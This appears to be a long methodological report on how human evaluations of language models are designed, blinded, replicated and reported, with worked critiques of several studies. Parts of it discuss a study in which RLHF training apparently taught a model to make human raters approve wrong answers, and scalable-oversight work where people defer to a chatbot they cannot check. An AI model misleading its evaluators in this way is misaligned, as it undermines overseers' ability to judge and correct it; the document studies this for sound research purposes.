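Another experiment, *Know Your Author* (2026), found no reliable effect. About 250 people each rated one of two short stories, which was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. We estimate a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.6 points for the gap between the human and AI labels. The upper end is almost half a standard deviation, so the study doesn't contradict Haverals and Martin. Their participants also saw both labels side by side, which may have made the source more prominent.

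In a third design, researchers tell readers the source partway through. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants gave their impressions of a text's author, learned what percentage of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, and then answered again. Each reader serves as their own comparison, but readers can easily see what the researchers changed and may adjust their answers because they think they should.

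All these labels concern whether AI was involved. Telling raters that an output comes from a stronger or weaker model might also change their scores, but we can't infer the size of that effect from these experiments.

### Can people recognize a model without its name?

Length, headings, bullet points and favorite phrases can reveal which model wrote a text, and software can now use these clues to identify some companies' models. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), AI models read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and guessed which company's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%, and the detectors usually mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude.

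Even very short answers can be enough to identify a model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models tend to give the same popular answers, but each also has unusual ones that it repeats. With 40 answers, a simple statistical method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

On public arenas, visitors can also ask a model what it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that asking "Who are you?" revealed the identity of every model tested more than 90% of the time, though usually only its family and not the exact version. Chatbot Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports using such questions to find 64 unreleased models from 10 companies, and failing to identify 14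 others.

People are probably much worse at this than software. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The median participant got 60% right. That figure may not apply to someone who reads one chatbot's prose every day and would recognize its style.

A comparison is less likely to be blind when the judge is an AI. AI judges can often identify the company behind a text when asked, and their choices shift a lot when they see a label. These findings don't establish whether AI judges use this ability when nobody asks them to, but removing the names is still weak evidence that an AI judge is blind.

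### Rewriting everything in one style

Si and colleagues did more than remove names when they compared human and AI research ideas. People and AI filled in the same template, with fields such as the problem, the proposed method and a step-by-step experiment plan. An AI model then rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Because rewriting could also change the content, the paper's first author checked each human proposal to make sure nothing had been lost.

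The 50% is encouraging but may be imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from 27% to 73% if it came from 20 independent judgments, and from 40% to 60% if it came from 100.

The person who did the content check knew which proposals were human. They could look for missing content but could not easily judge whether a proposal had become duller. The 49 people who wrote the human ideas could have better judged whether the rewritten versions still represented their ideas fairly.

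Rewriting also can't hide clues in the ideas themselves. Desai and colleagues tested whether AI models could tell if a human or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, regardless of which had written the prose. When AI had written the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly recognized 99% of human ideas and 89% of AI ideas. These texts were not research proposals, and some of those with human ideas had been only lightly edited by AI, which makes them easier to recognize. Si's reviewers were also people, working in 2024. But a researcher who repeated Si's study with AI reviewers today could not assume that rewriting kept the reviewers blind.

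### Hiding four things from psychiatrists

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model before and after it was trained to interview psychiatric patients. Google researchers and outside clinicians ran the study. In each of 60 scenarios, a psychiatrist played the same patient in two text conversations, one with each version of the model. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists then scored the 120 transcripts.

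The researchers hid four things from the panel:

- the hypothesis
- which condition each transcript belonged to
- the identity of the models
- which transcripts came from the same scenario

Panel members knew only that the study compared two conversational AI systems. The researchers removed length statistics and standardized line breaks, punctuation and headings. They also excluded psychiatrists who had helped develop the system or had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years. They chose the main outcome before anyone revealed the conditions, which protects against one kind of analyst bias. The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios.

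To keep the scoring blind, the researchers had only one psychiatrist score each transcript, and nobody scored both conversations from a scenario. Differences in strictness between psychiatrists therefore don't cancel out, but they shouldn't favor either version, because the researchers assigned transcripts without regard to condition. With one score per transcript, the researchers also couldn't measure how much psychiatrists would disagree about the same conversation.

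They also couldn't hide the length of the conversations. The trained version took a median of 60 turns, while the original took a median of 8 and never more than 17. Psychiatrists scored an average of eight transcripts each, and could probably have sorted most of them into two groups by length alone.

Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether scenarios with a bigger difference in length also had a bigger difference in scores. The correlation was 0.18, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.43, which is some evidence against a bias that grows with length. But if panel members recognized the longer kind of transcript and gave it a fixed bonus, an extra 30 turns would earn the same bonus as an extra 90, and the correlation could be zero despite the bias.

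The pattern of scores is more reassuring, because the gains should have been more even if the panel had simply favored one system. The largest gains were in taking the patient's medical history and asking about other symptoms, as we would expect if the trained version asked more questions. The smallest, 0.2 points on a five-point scale, was in building a relationship with the patient. Some favoritism is still possible, since the 18 clinical ratings were so closely related that, as the researchers acknowledge, a general impression may have influenced all of them.

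### When style is part of the result

Shortening the longer transcripts would have hidden the difference in length but also removed many of the questions the model had learned to ask. Any attempt to make outputs look alike can similarly change what the study estimates.

Suppose raters approve 60% of model A's outputs and 50% of model B's. After a third model rewrites all the outputs in one style, the rates are 57% and 53%. The ten-point gap is for the outputs users would see, and four points of it remain after this particular rewriting. The other six points aren't necessarily all due to style, because the rewriting may have clarified B's explanations or dropped useful details from A's.

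Which gap matters depends on the claim. Si and colleagues wanted to compare ideas, so it made sense to remove differences in writing. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers should compare the original outputs, because those are what customers will read.

Wen and colleagues were right to show raters the original outputs without naming the models. Their study is partly about persuasive style, and using a rewriting model to make both models' arguments equally fluent and consistent could have removed the effect they were looking for.

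Their raters could still have learned to recognize the trained model's style, such as its more consistent arguments or its dense programs with few helper functions. This style could have affected their judgments in two ways. A well-built argument may convince a rater on its own, which is the effect the study set out to measure. Or a rater may come to trust outputs in that style after seeing several, and this trust depends on what else the study showed them. This second effect is more likely in programming, where each person judged about 50 programs, than in reading, where we estimated that each person judged about 14 arguments per setting.

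Comparing each rater's first few judgments with their later ones would help separate the two, although practice and fatigue also change over time. Wen and colleagues could also have added a group of raters who saw rewritten arguments. If the increase in the false positive rate disappeared in that group, it would suggest that raters were persuaded mostly by the wording, though the original finding would still hold.

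Raters' knowledge of the study's purpose also matters. Wen and colleagues don't mention whether their raters knew the hypothesis. A rater who expected misleading arguments might have been suspicious of polished ones, which would have reduced the measured effect.

The same concern applies to the researchers' own reading of the outputs. Someone who knows which program came from the trained model may find that program harder to follow because they expect it to be. Wen and colleagues' counts of helper functions avoid this problem, because a count doesn't depend on what the reader expects. They could have avoided it for the arguments too, by asking someone to describe each one without knowing its source and then comparing the descriptions.

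### How to test blinding

The simplest test of blinding is to ask raters to guess the source of some outputs after they have finished rating, so that the question doesn't influence their scores. Researchers can then report the share of correct guesses with a confidence interval. To estimate this share to within 10 percentage points, they need about 100 independent guesses, and more if each rater makes several.

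Parikh gives a good example in which software guessed which model wrote which answers. He collected answers from ten models under random code names and recorded the software's guesses before reading the key. All ten guesses were right, with an interval from 69% to 100%. When the software used only the 20 best questions, it got eight right, and the interval of 44% to 97% is compatible with anything from mediocre to near-perfect identification.

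Raters who name the correct model 50% of the time may still be able to tell the two models apart. If all raters sort the outputs into the right two groups but half the raters swap the models' names, average accuracy is 50%, yet every rater could be favoring one group. To detect this, researchers can show raters three outputs, two from one model and one from the other, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

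An accuracy above 50% is also hard to interpret, because people use quality as a clue. In the picture test that Chen and colleagues analyzed, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think that a human had made a picture if it was their favorite. This estimate compares each person's judgments of different pictures and adjusts for differences between the pictures. The team found the same pattern in an experiment where 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human", although the AI poems had higher ratings.

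Raters asked to guess which of two AI models wrote each output may assume that the better output came from the better-known model. If they always guess this way and prefer that model's output 65% of the time, they will be right 65% of the time without recognizing either model. Asking for the reason behind each guess can help show whether a rater recognized the model, as "it used the same three headings again" suggests, or guessed from quality, as in "it was the better answer."

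Researchers can also estimate how much bias a given amount of recognition could cause. Let q be the share of raters' beliefs about the source that are correct, and L the gap between results with correct labels and with swapped labels. If beliefs affect ratings as much as labels do, then roughly

bias = (2q − 1) × L / 2

With Haverals and Martin's gap of 13.7 points, raters who identified the source correctly 60% of the time would shift the result by about 1.4 points, and raters who were right 98% of the time would shift it by 6.6 points. Imperfect blinding may matter little when one model leads by 20 points, but it could decide the winner when the lead is 2. L has to come from similar raters and a similar task. A rater who only suspects the source may also react less than one who has read a label.

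### Authors as raters, and studies that can't be blind

Authors are the hardest raters to blind. They know the hypothesis and the expected winner, and may have read hundreds of the models' outputs while developing the study. Even if someone else removes the models' names, the authors may recognize a model's style.

A similar problem arises when an author selects the outputs. In Si's study, the first author hand-picked one set of AI ideas, knowing that they came from AI. This was acceptable because the researchers reported that set separately, as an estimate of the best the system could do with human help. Presenting those ideas as the system's typical output would have been misleading.

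Sometimes only the authors have the expertise to rate the outputs. They can then record all their scores before anyone learns which model produced which output, and report them separately from outside raters' scores. Combining the two sets can hide a bias. If one of three raters is an author who adds a point to the favored model's scores, the average gap grows by a third of a point, which could be as large as the difference under study.

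In other studies, researchers cannot hide the difference between the systems. Participants usually notice whether they are talking or typing, and how quickly a system responds. The psychiatrists who played patients each spoke to both versions, at least 48 hours apart, and almost certainly noticed that one interview was much longer.

A separate panel that scores only the conversation records can reduce the problem, as in that study. The role-players and the panel both favored the trained version, by 0.55 and 0.73 points respectively on five-point scales, although they answered partly different questions. Researchers can also give each participant only one system, without saying that another exists, or measure something that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether the participant reached the right answer. Wen and colleagues' gold labels provide such a measure of the outputs' correctness,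 but whether a rater finds an output convincing will always depend partly on what the rater believes about its source.

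## How common are these errors in published studies?

Nobody has counted how many published comparisons analyze the wrong unit, select outputs by correctness or fail to blind their raters. Reviewers have counted what hundreds of papers report, but finding out what happened in a study is harder because someone has to obtain its data and code or run it again.

### What do papers report?

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, surveyed papers from the main computational linguistics conferences. They started with 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025 and used keywords and AI models to find 1,891 in which people judged long texts written by a model. Five coders read 284 of these in full, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked each for 20 details that matter for repeating the study. A paper got credit for any information about a detail, however little.

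The median paper reported 7 of the 20, although Mei and colleagues would expect about 15 in most studies. These are some of the results:

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What quality the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
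| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Sample size chosen by a power calculation | 0% |

The 9% figure is imperfect because it excludes papers that gave only a p-value and includes papers that gave only the spread of individual scores. Even so, most of these papers give no measure of how uncertain their human results are.

Among the papers that reported these numbers, the median study had 3 raters and 170 judged samples. If each of two models had 170 outputs and all the judgments were independent, the study would have 80% power to detect only gaps in approval of about 15 percentage points or more. Its power for a claim about people in general would be even lower, because it had only three raters.

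The percentages are approximate. In a test on five papers, the three junior coders agreed with the two lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, a kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The same paper gives 73% and 0.54 in a sample paragraph meant to show others how to report such details. Coding mistakes matter most for rare practices. If coders wrongly ticked 5% of the papers that had no measure of uncertainty, about half of the 9% recorded as having one would be mistakes.

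The sample also overrepresented one conference, ACL 2024, which supplied 38% of the papers drawn for coding but only 17% of the eligible papers at the six conferences covered. Mei and colleagues describe no weights to correct for this. The effect is probably small, because an AI model's coding of all 1,891 papers showed similar reporting from year to year.

A bigger limitation is that the coders recorded whether a paper reported each detail, not whether its methods were correct. A paper could report all 20 details and still calculate its p-values wrongly. None of the questions concerned blinding, the choice of items or the reuse of raters, so the survey can't show how often researchers mention these or get them wrong.

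### Small panels in medicine

Small panels are also common in medical studies. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) examined 71 studies in which people judged models' answers on health topics. By our count from its table, 47 of the 71 used five or fewer raters, including 22 that used only one or two.

Panels of one or two people give almost no idea of how much other clinicians would disagree. This matters less if the raters only check facts against a clear guideline. But in many of the studies, raters also judged qualities such as relevance and clarity, and Yang and colleagues found that researchers used the same word for different things, such as "usefulness" for relevance, completeness or clarity.

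Some panels also came from the wrong population for the claim. In several studies, clinicians judged whether patients would find an answer understandable or empathetic. Adding more clinicians would make such a result more precise, but it would not show what patients think.

Yang and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, and they excluded 105 reports on selecting or optimizing models. Model comparisons still make up 38 of the 71 studies, but the excluded reports might have used larger panels or better statistics. An earlier review of 142 studies, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024), also found gaps in reliability.

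### Mistakes that readers can't see

ReproHum, the project that uncovered the overly strict rule for deleting ratings, selected six experiments from papers published between 2018 and 2022. It chose them by a systematic procedure, not because they looked suspicious. Thomson and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the six.

In one study, raters marked factual errors in generated texts, but the analysis code kept only the last error in each sentence, so a sentence with three errors counted the same as a sentence with one. This kind of bug favors the worst system because its sentences are the most likely to contain several errors.

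In another paper, raters had to type their scores for all the sentences of a text into a single box, separated by commas. Some entered two scores for three sentences, so there is no way to know which sentence they skipped. A third paper stated that the researchers had used 50 items in each of two conditions, when they had used 25. A reader who calculated a standard error from the stated number would get one about 30% too small.

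Not all of these flaws affect a study's results, so the finding doesn't mean that all six conclusions were wrong. One flaw was that researchers had published the identification codes of their crowd workers, which is an ethical problem but doesn't change any result. Another was a script that would have shown raters one system's outputs twice and never shown them another's. The researchers said they had introduced that mistake while documenting their code after the experiment, so it would have misled only people who tried to repeat the work.

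The six experiments may also be better than average. Only 13% of the researchers the project contacted were willing and able to supply what was needed to repeat their experiments. We would not expect experiments with lost or undocumented materials to contain fewer mistakes.

Peer review rarely catches such problems. Reiter points out in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that reviewers usually can't see the code, the raters' interface or the raw data, and would seldom have time to check them. Reiter also describes an analysis of papers submitted to a medical journal, in which Carlisle judged 1% of them worthless from the text alone, but 26% when the detailed data were available.

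### What happened when other teams repeated the studies?

In a repeat, a new team collects new judgments, usually of the same outputs. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments, all organized through ReproHum. The table shows how many pairs of systems the new raters ranked in the same order as the original raters did.

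| What raters judged | Raters in the original | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a rephrased question keeps its meaning | unknown | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Overall quality of summaries of long documents | 2 or 4 (the overview gives both) | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
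| Whether a sentence made more positive keeps its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats preserved every ranking, but this is stronger evidence when more systems were ranked. A random order would match the original ranking of four systems 1 time in 24, but would match a ranking of two systems half the time. In the two worst cases, the new raters matched fewer pairs than expected by chance.

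The definitions show how badly a two-person panel can go wrong. The original two raters agreed that there were errors in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. The new pair found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. Either the first pair saw large differences that didn't exist or the second pair missed real ones, and two pairs are too few to tell which. Belz and colleagues also gave the task to AI models, which ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters. This is some evidence for the original result, since the question was about facts rather than taste, but labels from an expert would be better.

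Across all the ReproNLP repeats from 2023 to 2025, experiments with more raters tended to give more similar scores the second time. In 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters, scores varied between runs by less than 23% of their average, after a correction for the small number of runs. The number of raters may not be the whole reason, because Belz and colleagues also found that complex tasks repeated less well, and researchers may hire more people for tasks simple enough for crowd workers.

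### Why some results repeat so easily

One of the most successful repeats in the table tested four systems that rephrase questions. In the original study, by Hosking and Lapata, the systems scored 58, −6, −12 and −39 for preserving meaning, on a scale from −100 (losing every comparison) to 100 (winning every one). *ReproHum #0744-02* (Steen and Markert, 2025) recruited 120 new people and got 57, −3, −9 and −46.

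Steen and Markert then looked at why the winning system scored higher. It had copied its input in 46% of cases, and a copy keeps the meaning. The losing system often produced a marker for an unknown word where an important word should have been. They wrote a rule that favors a copy, avoids the unknown-word marker and otherwise picks at random. The rule alone nearly reproduced the human scores, except that it swapped the order of the two middle systems.

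This replication succeeded largely because the systems differed so much that nearly any group of raters would have identified the best and the worst. Its success is little evidence that the same method could separate two current models that both write fluent, sensible answers.

The two middle systems are a better test. In the repeat study, one won 53.2% of 600 judgments against the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Belz and colleagues correctly count this pair as ranked the same way, but a ranking can repeat even if neither study has shown that the difference is real. If two systems are equally good, a second study will put them in the original order half the time.

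The least successful attempt to repeat a meaning judgment involved a 2022 study by Reif and colleagues. Language models rewrote sentences in a more positive style, and raters scored from 0 to 100 how well each rewrite kept the meaning. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) collected new scores for the same 50 sentences. The method that scored highest in the original study, with 90 points, scored lowest in the repeat, with 46. Rewrites by people scored highest in the repeat, although they had scored no higher than most of the automatic rewrites in the original.

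The new raters barely agreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.10, where 0 is chance. The original raters were professionals who had discussed ten practice examples with the researchers, while the new ones were crowd workers who had only written instructions. Onderková and colleagues suspect that this practice made the difference, because it is not obvious how much meaning a gloomy sentence can keep once someone has made it cheerful. If they are right, the original scores measure how people judge after learning the researchers' interpretation, which can be useful to know but is different from what an ordinary reader would think.

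### When the result holds but the explanation may not

Researchers may misinterpret even a sound result. One example is from scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people using a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either unaided people or the chatbot alone. The researchers suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the chatbot.

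In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% alone. The chatbot is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers on every question they don't know, the pair scores 40 + 0.65 × 60 = 79%, more than either scores alone, without the person examining any arguments. With a better chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 97%, and the person adds only 2 points to the chatbot's score, down from 14. The method would then fail when supervision mattered most, because the person can't catch errors on questions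 beyond their knowledge.

The evidence for this explanation comes from the length of the chats. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. In a second set of data, collected with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If success had depended mainly on cross-examination, we might expect longer chats to have produced right answers more often. The link between longer chats and wrong answers did not appear on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Recchia and colleagues explain that participants had no time to read the whole story, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

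This evidence is indirect because people probably chat for longer when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often, so cross-examination could still have helped on each question. The tests also treat about 400 attempts as independent, although the same people made many of them. The first MMLU result (p = 0.013) would lose significance if the true variance were 1.6 times what the tests assume, but the second would stay significant until it was about six times as large. The transcripts therefore make the simpler explanation plausible but don't rule out the original one.

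### Checking three recent studies

The two repeats give enough detail for a closer check, as does an experiment that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe in an extended version of *Confirmation Bias*. They asked 192 people four difficult two-option questions each. Everyone could question a chatbot, and half first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers.

In the table, "flawed" means the researchers did something that can give a misleading result, while "not stated" means only that the main text doesn't specify whether they did.

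| | Recchia and colleagues, 192 people | Steen and Markert, 120 people | Onderková and colleagues, 6 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How did they choose the items?** | Sound: one question per topic from a pool of 192, with a fixed and published share of chatbot errors | Sound for a repeat: the original 200 questions, with a warning that others might give different results | Sound for a repeat: the original 50 sentences |
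| **Did they select results by something the treatment could change?** | No: they classified the chatbot's answers as right or wrong before the experiment | No: all systems' outputs count | No: all systems' outputs count, apart from a few ratings lost in saving |
| **What did they count as the sample?** | Mixed: people in the main comparison, single answers in some other tests | Mostly sound: batches with separate raters and questions | Flawed: apparently about 140 ratings, although only six people gave them |
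| **How did they reuse raters?** | Sound: each person worked under one condition | Mostly sound: one batch per person, but each person saw every output three times | Acceptable: each person scored all six versions side by side, which cancels strictness but allows contrast |
| **Was it blind?** | Not possible: people had to know they were questioning an AI | Order shuffled; hiding of system names not stated | Hiding of names and shuffling not stated |

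Recchia and colleagues handled wrong answers well. Among the questions the chatbot had got wrong beforehand, people who read both arguments answered more accurately than those who didn't. This comparison is sound because the questions were classified first, so reading the arguments couldn't change the classification. In at least 20 conversations, the chatbot then gave the right answer. The study kept these cases even though they no longer showed a chatbot error. Dropping them could have biased the comparison, because what the chatbot says depends partly on what the person asks.

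Recchia and colleagues correctly report that the arguments gave people no overall advantage. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, and people who did not were right 69% of the time. That difference is only 4 points, with a standard error of almost 3, and the direct test found no significant benefit. Readers could make the common mistake of inferring a benefit from separate comparisons with the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time. People who did not see the arguments scored significantly below it (p = 0.003), while people who did see them did not (p = 0.37).

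The published figures show that the main comparison, of all participants against the chatbot, counted people rather than separate answers. The researchers report t = −2.74 and p = 0.007. A test on 192 people gives that p-value, while a test on 768 answers would give 0.006. For some other hypotheses, the models with random effects for people and questions failed to fit properly, so the researchers also published simpler models that treat all answers as independent. Readers can compare the two to see where the choice matters. For the finding that people moved less toward the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, the p-value was 0.02 in the simple model and 0.03 in the full one.

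Steen and Markert gave each batch five questions and three raters that appeared in no other batch. A batch's average therefore varies with both the raters and the questions, and 40 such averages can be compared without a complicated model. In the original study, one person could judge any number of batches, so its batch averages may have been less independent.

Their analysis of variance, which follows the original study, wrongly treats the four scores in a batch as unrelated. One system's win is another's loss, so the scores always add up to zero. Ignoring this makes the standard error of a difference about 13% too small on average. With gaps as large as these, the correction would hardly matter, and would only make the gap between the two middle systems less convincing.

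Their raters may also have learned to recognize some systems. A rater who had seen several outputs with unknown-word markers could guess that the next output with a marker came from the same system. But the marker removes part of the question's meaning, so raters were supposed to score those outputs lower.

Onderková and colleagues published confidence intervals and agreement figures, which Reif and colleagues had not reported for their ratings. However, the intervals seem to leave out the differences between raters. They also leave out the uncertainty in the original averages, which came from six people too. The researchers cite another test, with a p-value of 0.031, as evidence that the ranks had changed, but the test gives that value whenever all six scores move in the same direction, as they did here. The result supports the conclusion that the new raters were stricter, but it is not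 evidence that the order of the systems changed.

Recchia and colleagues used a stronger design for their main experiment, which tested whether research guidelines from a model helped people check that model's answers online. They chose the number of participants by simulation, planned the tests in advance and compared one total per person. With 106 people answering 48 questions each, the experiment had 90% power to detect an improvement of about four questions. They found no significant benefit, which is fairly good evidence against a gain that large, but not against a gain of one or two questions.

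Blinding was weaker. In the second round of recruitment, the instructions told everyone that some participants would see guidelines and others would not. People who saw none knew they were missing something, and may have searched harder to make up for it or put in less effort. The researchers could have avoided this by describing to each person only the procedure they would follow.

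## What should a study report so that its claim can be relied on?

We could check those three studies because their researchers published far more detail than most papers contain. Existing reporting standards would help other researchers publish similar detail, but they leave out some of the numbers needed for such a check.

### What existing standards cover

The most detailed standard is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for recording how people judged a system's outputs. Belz and Thomson (2025) drew on their experience with the ReproNLP repeats for its third version, *HEDS 3.0*. Mei and colleagues recommend a shorter list of the 20 details they looked for in their survey.

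| Problem | Questions in HEDS 3.0 | The 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Number of outputs per system and how researchers selected them | Number of outputs |
| Results on a subset | None | None |
| Sample size | Number of raters, and statistical power of the sample of outputs | Number of raters, and whether a power calculation set the sample size |
| Statistical test | Method for effect size and significance | Any standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval |
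| Reuse and removal of raters | Whether researchers removed raters or ratings, and whether they were raters themselves | Recruitment restrictions and any filtering of the data |
| Blinding | What information raters saw | None |

Neither standard has a question specifically about the size of each stratum, the weights, the rule that defines a subset, the number of ratings each person gave each model, or a test of blinding. Researchers could report some of these under broader questions, but they would have to think of doing so themselves. For example, Wen and colleagues would have to choose "Other" and explain their sampling, because the HEDS option for stratified sampling describes strata that make a sample representative and theirs made it unrepresentative.

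Two HEDS instructions could also mislead readers. Under the first, researchers leave excluded raters out of the number they report, so Wen's team would enter 35 for reading and 10 for programming, although it hired 45 and 20. Under the second, they report statistical power only for the sample of outputs, so a study with 3,000 outputs and three raters could record high power and still be unable to show which model people in general prefer.

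A paper can do well on these standards and still leave its main result hard to check. By our count, Wen and colleagues report at least 11 of the 20 details, including pay, recruitment and a picture of the interface, while the median paper in the survey reported 7. But they did not publish their weights, which are not among the 20 details.

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives advice on designing a study. It lists too few raters or items among the main causes of inconsistent results, and recommends shuffling outputs so that their order doesn't reveal the model. Even with shuffling, raters may recognize a model by its style.

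People often change their minds when they rate something twice, so Elangovan and colleagues propose borrowing a method from recommendation systems that drops a person's inconsistent ratings and keeps the most neutral of the rest. Keeping the most neutral rating pulls scores toward the middle of the scale, which can make a real difference between models look smaller. Researchers who use this method should also publish the results without it.

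Conferences have checklists that authors complete when they submit a paper. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) identified 22 recurring concerns in 257 papers about evaluation. The checklist for the main computational linguistics conferences addresses 8 of them, and the one for the machine learning conference NeurIPS addresses 6. Both have an item on statistical uncertainty, but neither has one on statistical power or the design of comparisons.

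Medical researchers have their own guidelines, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials of AI systems, TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models in health care, and CHART for studies of chatbots that give health advice. A medical study that follows one of these can also report the numbers below.

### A minimum report

Each item in this table would help readers notice a particular mistake.

| What to report | Mistake it can expose |
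|---|---|
| The estimand: the models, outputs, items, raters and conditions that the claim covers | A claim about all users that rests on one panel or one mix of questions |
| The source of the items, each stratum's size in the dataset and in the sample, and the weights | A result that describes an artificial mix of items |
| Results on all items beside any subset, with the subset's size and the rule that defines it | A change in which outputs are wrong that looks like a change in raters' judgment |
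| Numbers of raters and items, ratings per output, and ratings per rater for each model | A large number of ratings that came from very few people or items |
| A test that treats both raters and items as samples | A significant result that other raters or items might not reproduce |
| A 95% interval for the headline figure | A precise-looking estimate that could be far off, or a p-value that belongs to a different result |
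| The number of models each rater judged, the order, and any other role the rater had | Carry-over, or several results that share the same luck |
| The number of raters and ratings removed, the rule, when researchers set it, and the results without it | Removals that favor one model or narrow the population |
| What raters and analysts knew, and how often raters could guess the source | Scores that reflect a model's reputation |
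| Which analyses the researchers planned, and how many others they ran | A lucky result picked from several |
| Anonymized individual ratings and the analysis code | Programming mistakes, and most of the mistakes above |

A study can use a simpler test if it makes claims only about what its own raters prefer. The researchers should then state that limit in the abstract as well as the methods section.

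Readers can also use these counts to check the arithmetic. The number of raters times the average number of ratings each gave must equal the number of outputs times the average number of ratings each received. If a study reports that 35 people each judged 14 of its 500 outputs, they made only 490 judgments, too few to cover every output. Either some outputs went unjudged or some people judged more than 14.

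### The minimum report in use

Here is a methods paragraph that Wen and colleagues could have published for the reading task with the task-specific reward. A bold question mark stands for information missing from their paper.

> We estimate how training changes the mistakes that paid, experienced readers make when they have three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-option QuALITY question. Of the **?** questions in the dataset, both models answered **?** correctly and **?** wrongly, and only one model was right on the other **?**. We drew 100, 100 and 50 questions at random from these three groups and weighted each question by its group's size divided by the number drawn. We hired 45 readers and removed 10 after a practice round of ten judgments, mainly for low accuracy. The cutoff was **?**, and we set it **?** the practice round. The other 35 judged an average of **?** answers from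 the initial model and **?** from the trained model, and each answer received **?** judgments. Nobody judged the same question twice. Of these readers, **?** also took part in our comparison using the general reward. Readers did not know which model had written an answer, and their guesses were right **?** of the time. They **?** our hypothesis. Before we collected any judgments, we planned to test **?**. When we added the last 50 questions, we had seen **?** of the results. We computed intervals by resampling readers and resampling questions within each group.

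The researchers could have filled 13 of the paragraph's 14 gaps with information they already had. The other gap, the guessing test, would have needed extra work from raters.

The sizes of the three groups are the most important to report, because the standard error of the change in correctness could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points, depending on how many questions only one model got right. The number of judgments is second, because it could explain why the p-value for the general reward is so much lower than we would expect from about 250 judgments per model. For programming, the paper gives a correlation of 0.63 between raters, so at least some programs had more than one rater, but readers can't tell how many did or whether the extra judgments count in the main results.

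A results table for the same setting might look like this. The estimates in parentheses are ours. The interval for the error rate comes from the published p-value, and the other intervals assume one independent judgment per output.

| Result | Items | Change after training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | All, weighted | Very small | **?** |
| Approval rate | All, weighted | +6.0 points | **?** (about −4 to 16) |
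| Evaluation error rate | All, weighted | +15.6 points | **?** (about 6 to 26) |
| Outputs both wrong and approved | All, weighted | **?** (about +11 points) | **?** (about 3 to 18) |
| False positive rate | Both models wrong | +24.1 points | **?** (about 11 to 38) |
| False positive rate | All wrong outputs of each model | **?** | **?** |
| True positive rate | All correct outputs of each model | **?** | **?** |

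With this table, readers could see that the evidence for a rise in mistakes is much stronger than the evidence for a rise in approval. They could also see that 24.1 points is an estimate for one subset of questions, and that the true increase there might be half as large. The last row would help them judge whether raters had become more lenient or less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

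Publishing the individual judgments would make most of these gaps harmless, because readers could calculate the missing figures themselves. One row per judgment is enough, giving the model, the stratum, the gold label, the rater's confidence, the date or position in the sequence, and random IDs for the rater and item. Publishing the study's code is just as useful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* came with its training code, and *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique of that paper, could not have shown how severely the original study had shortened the stories without that code.

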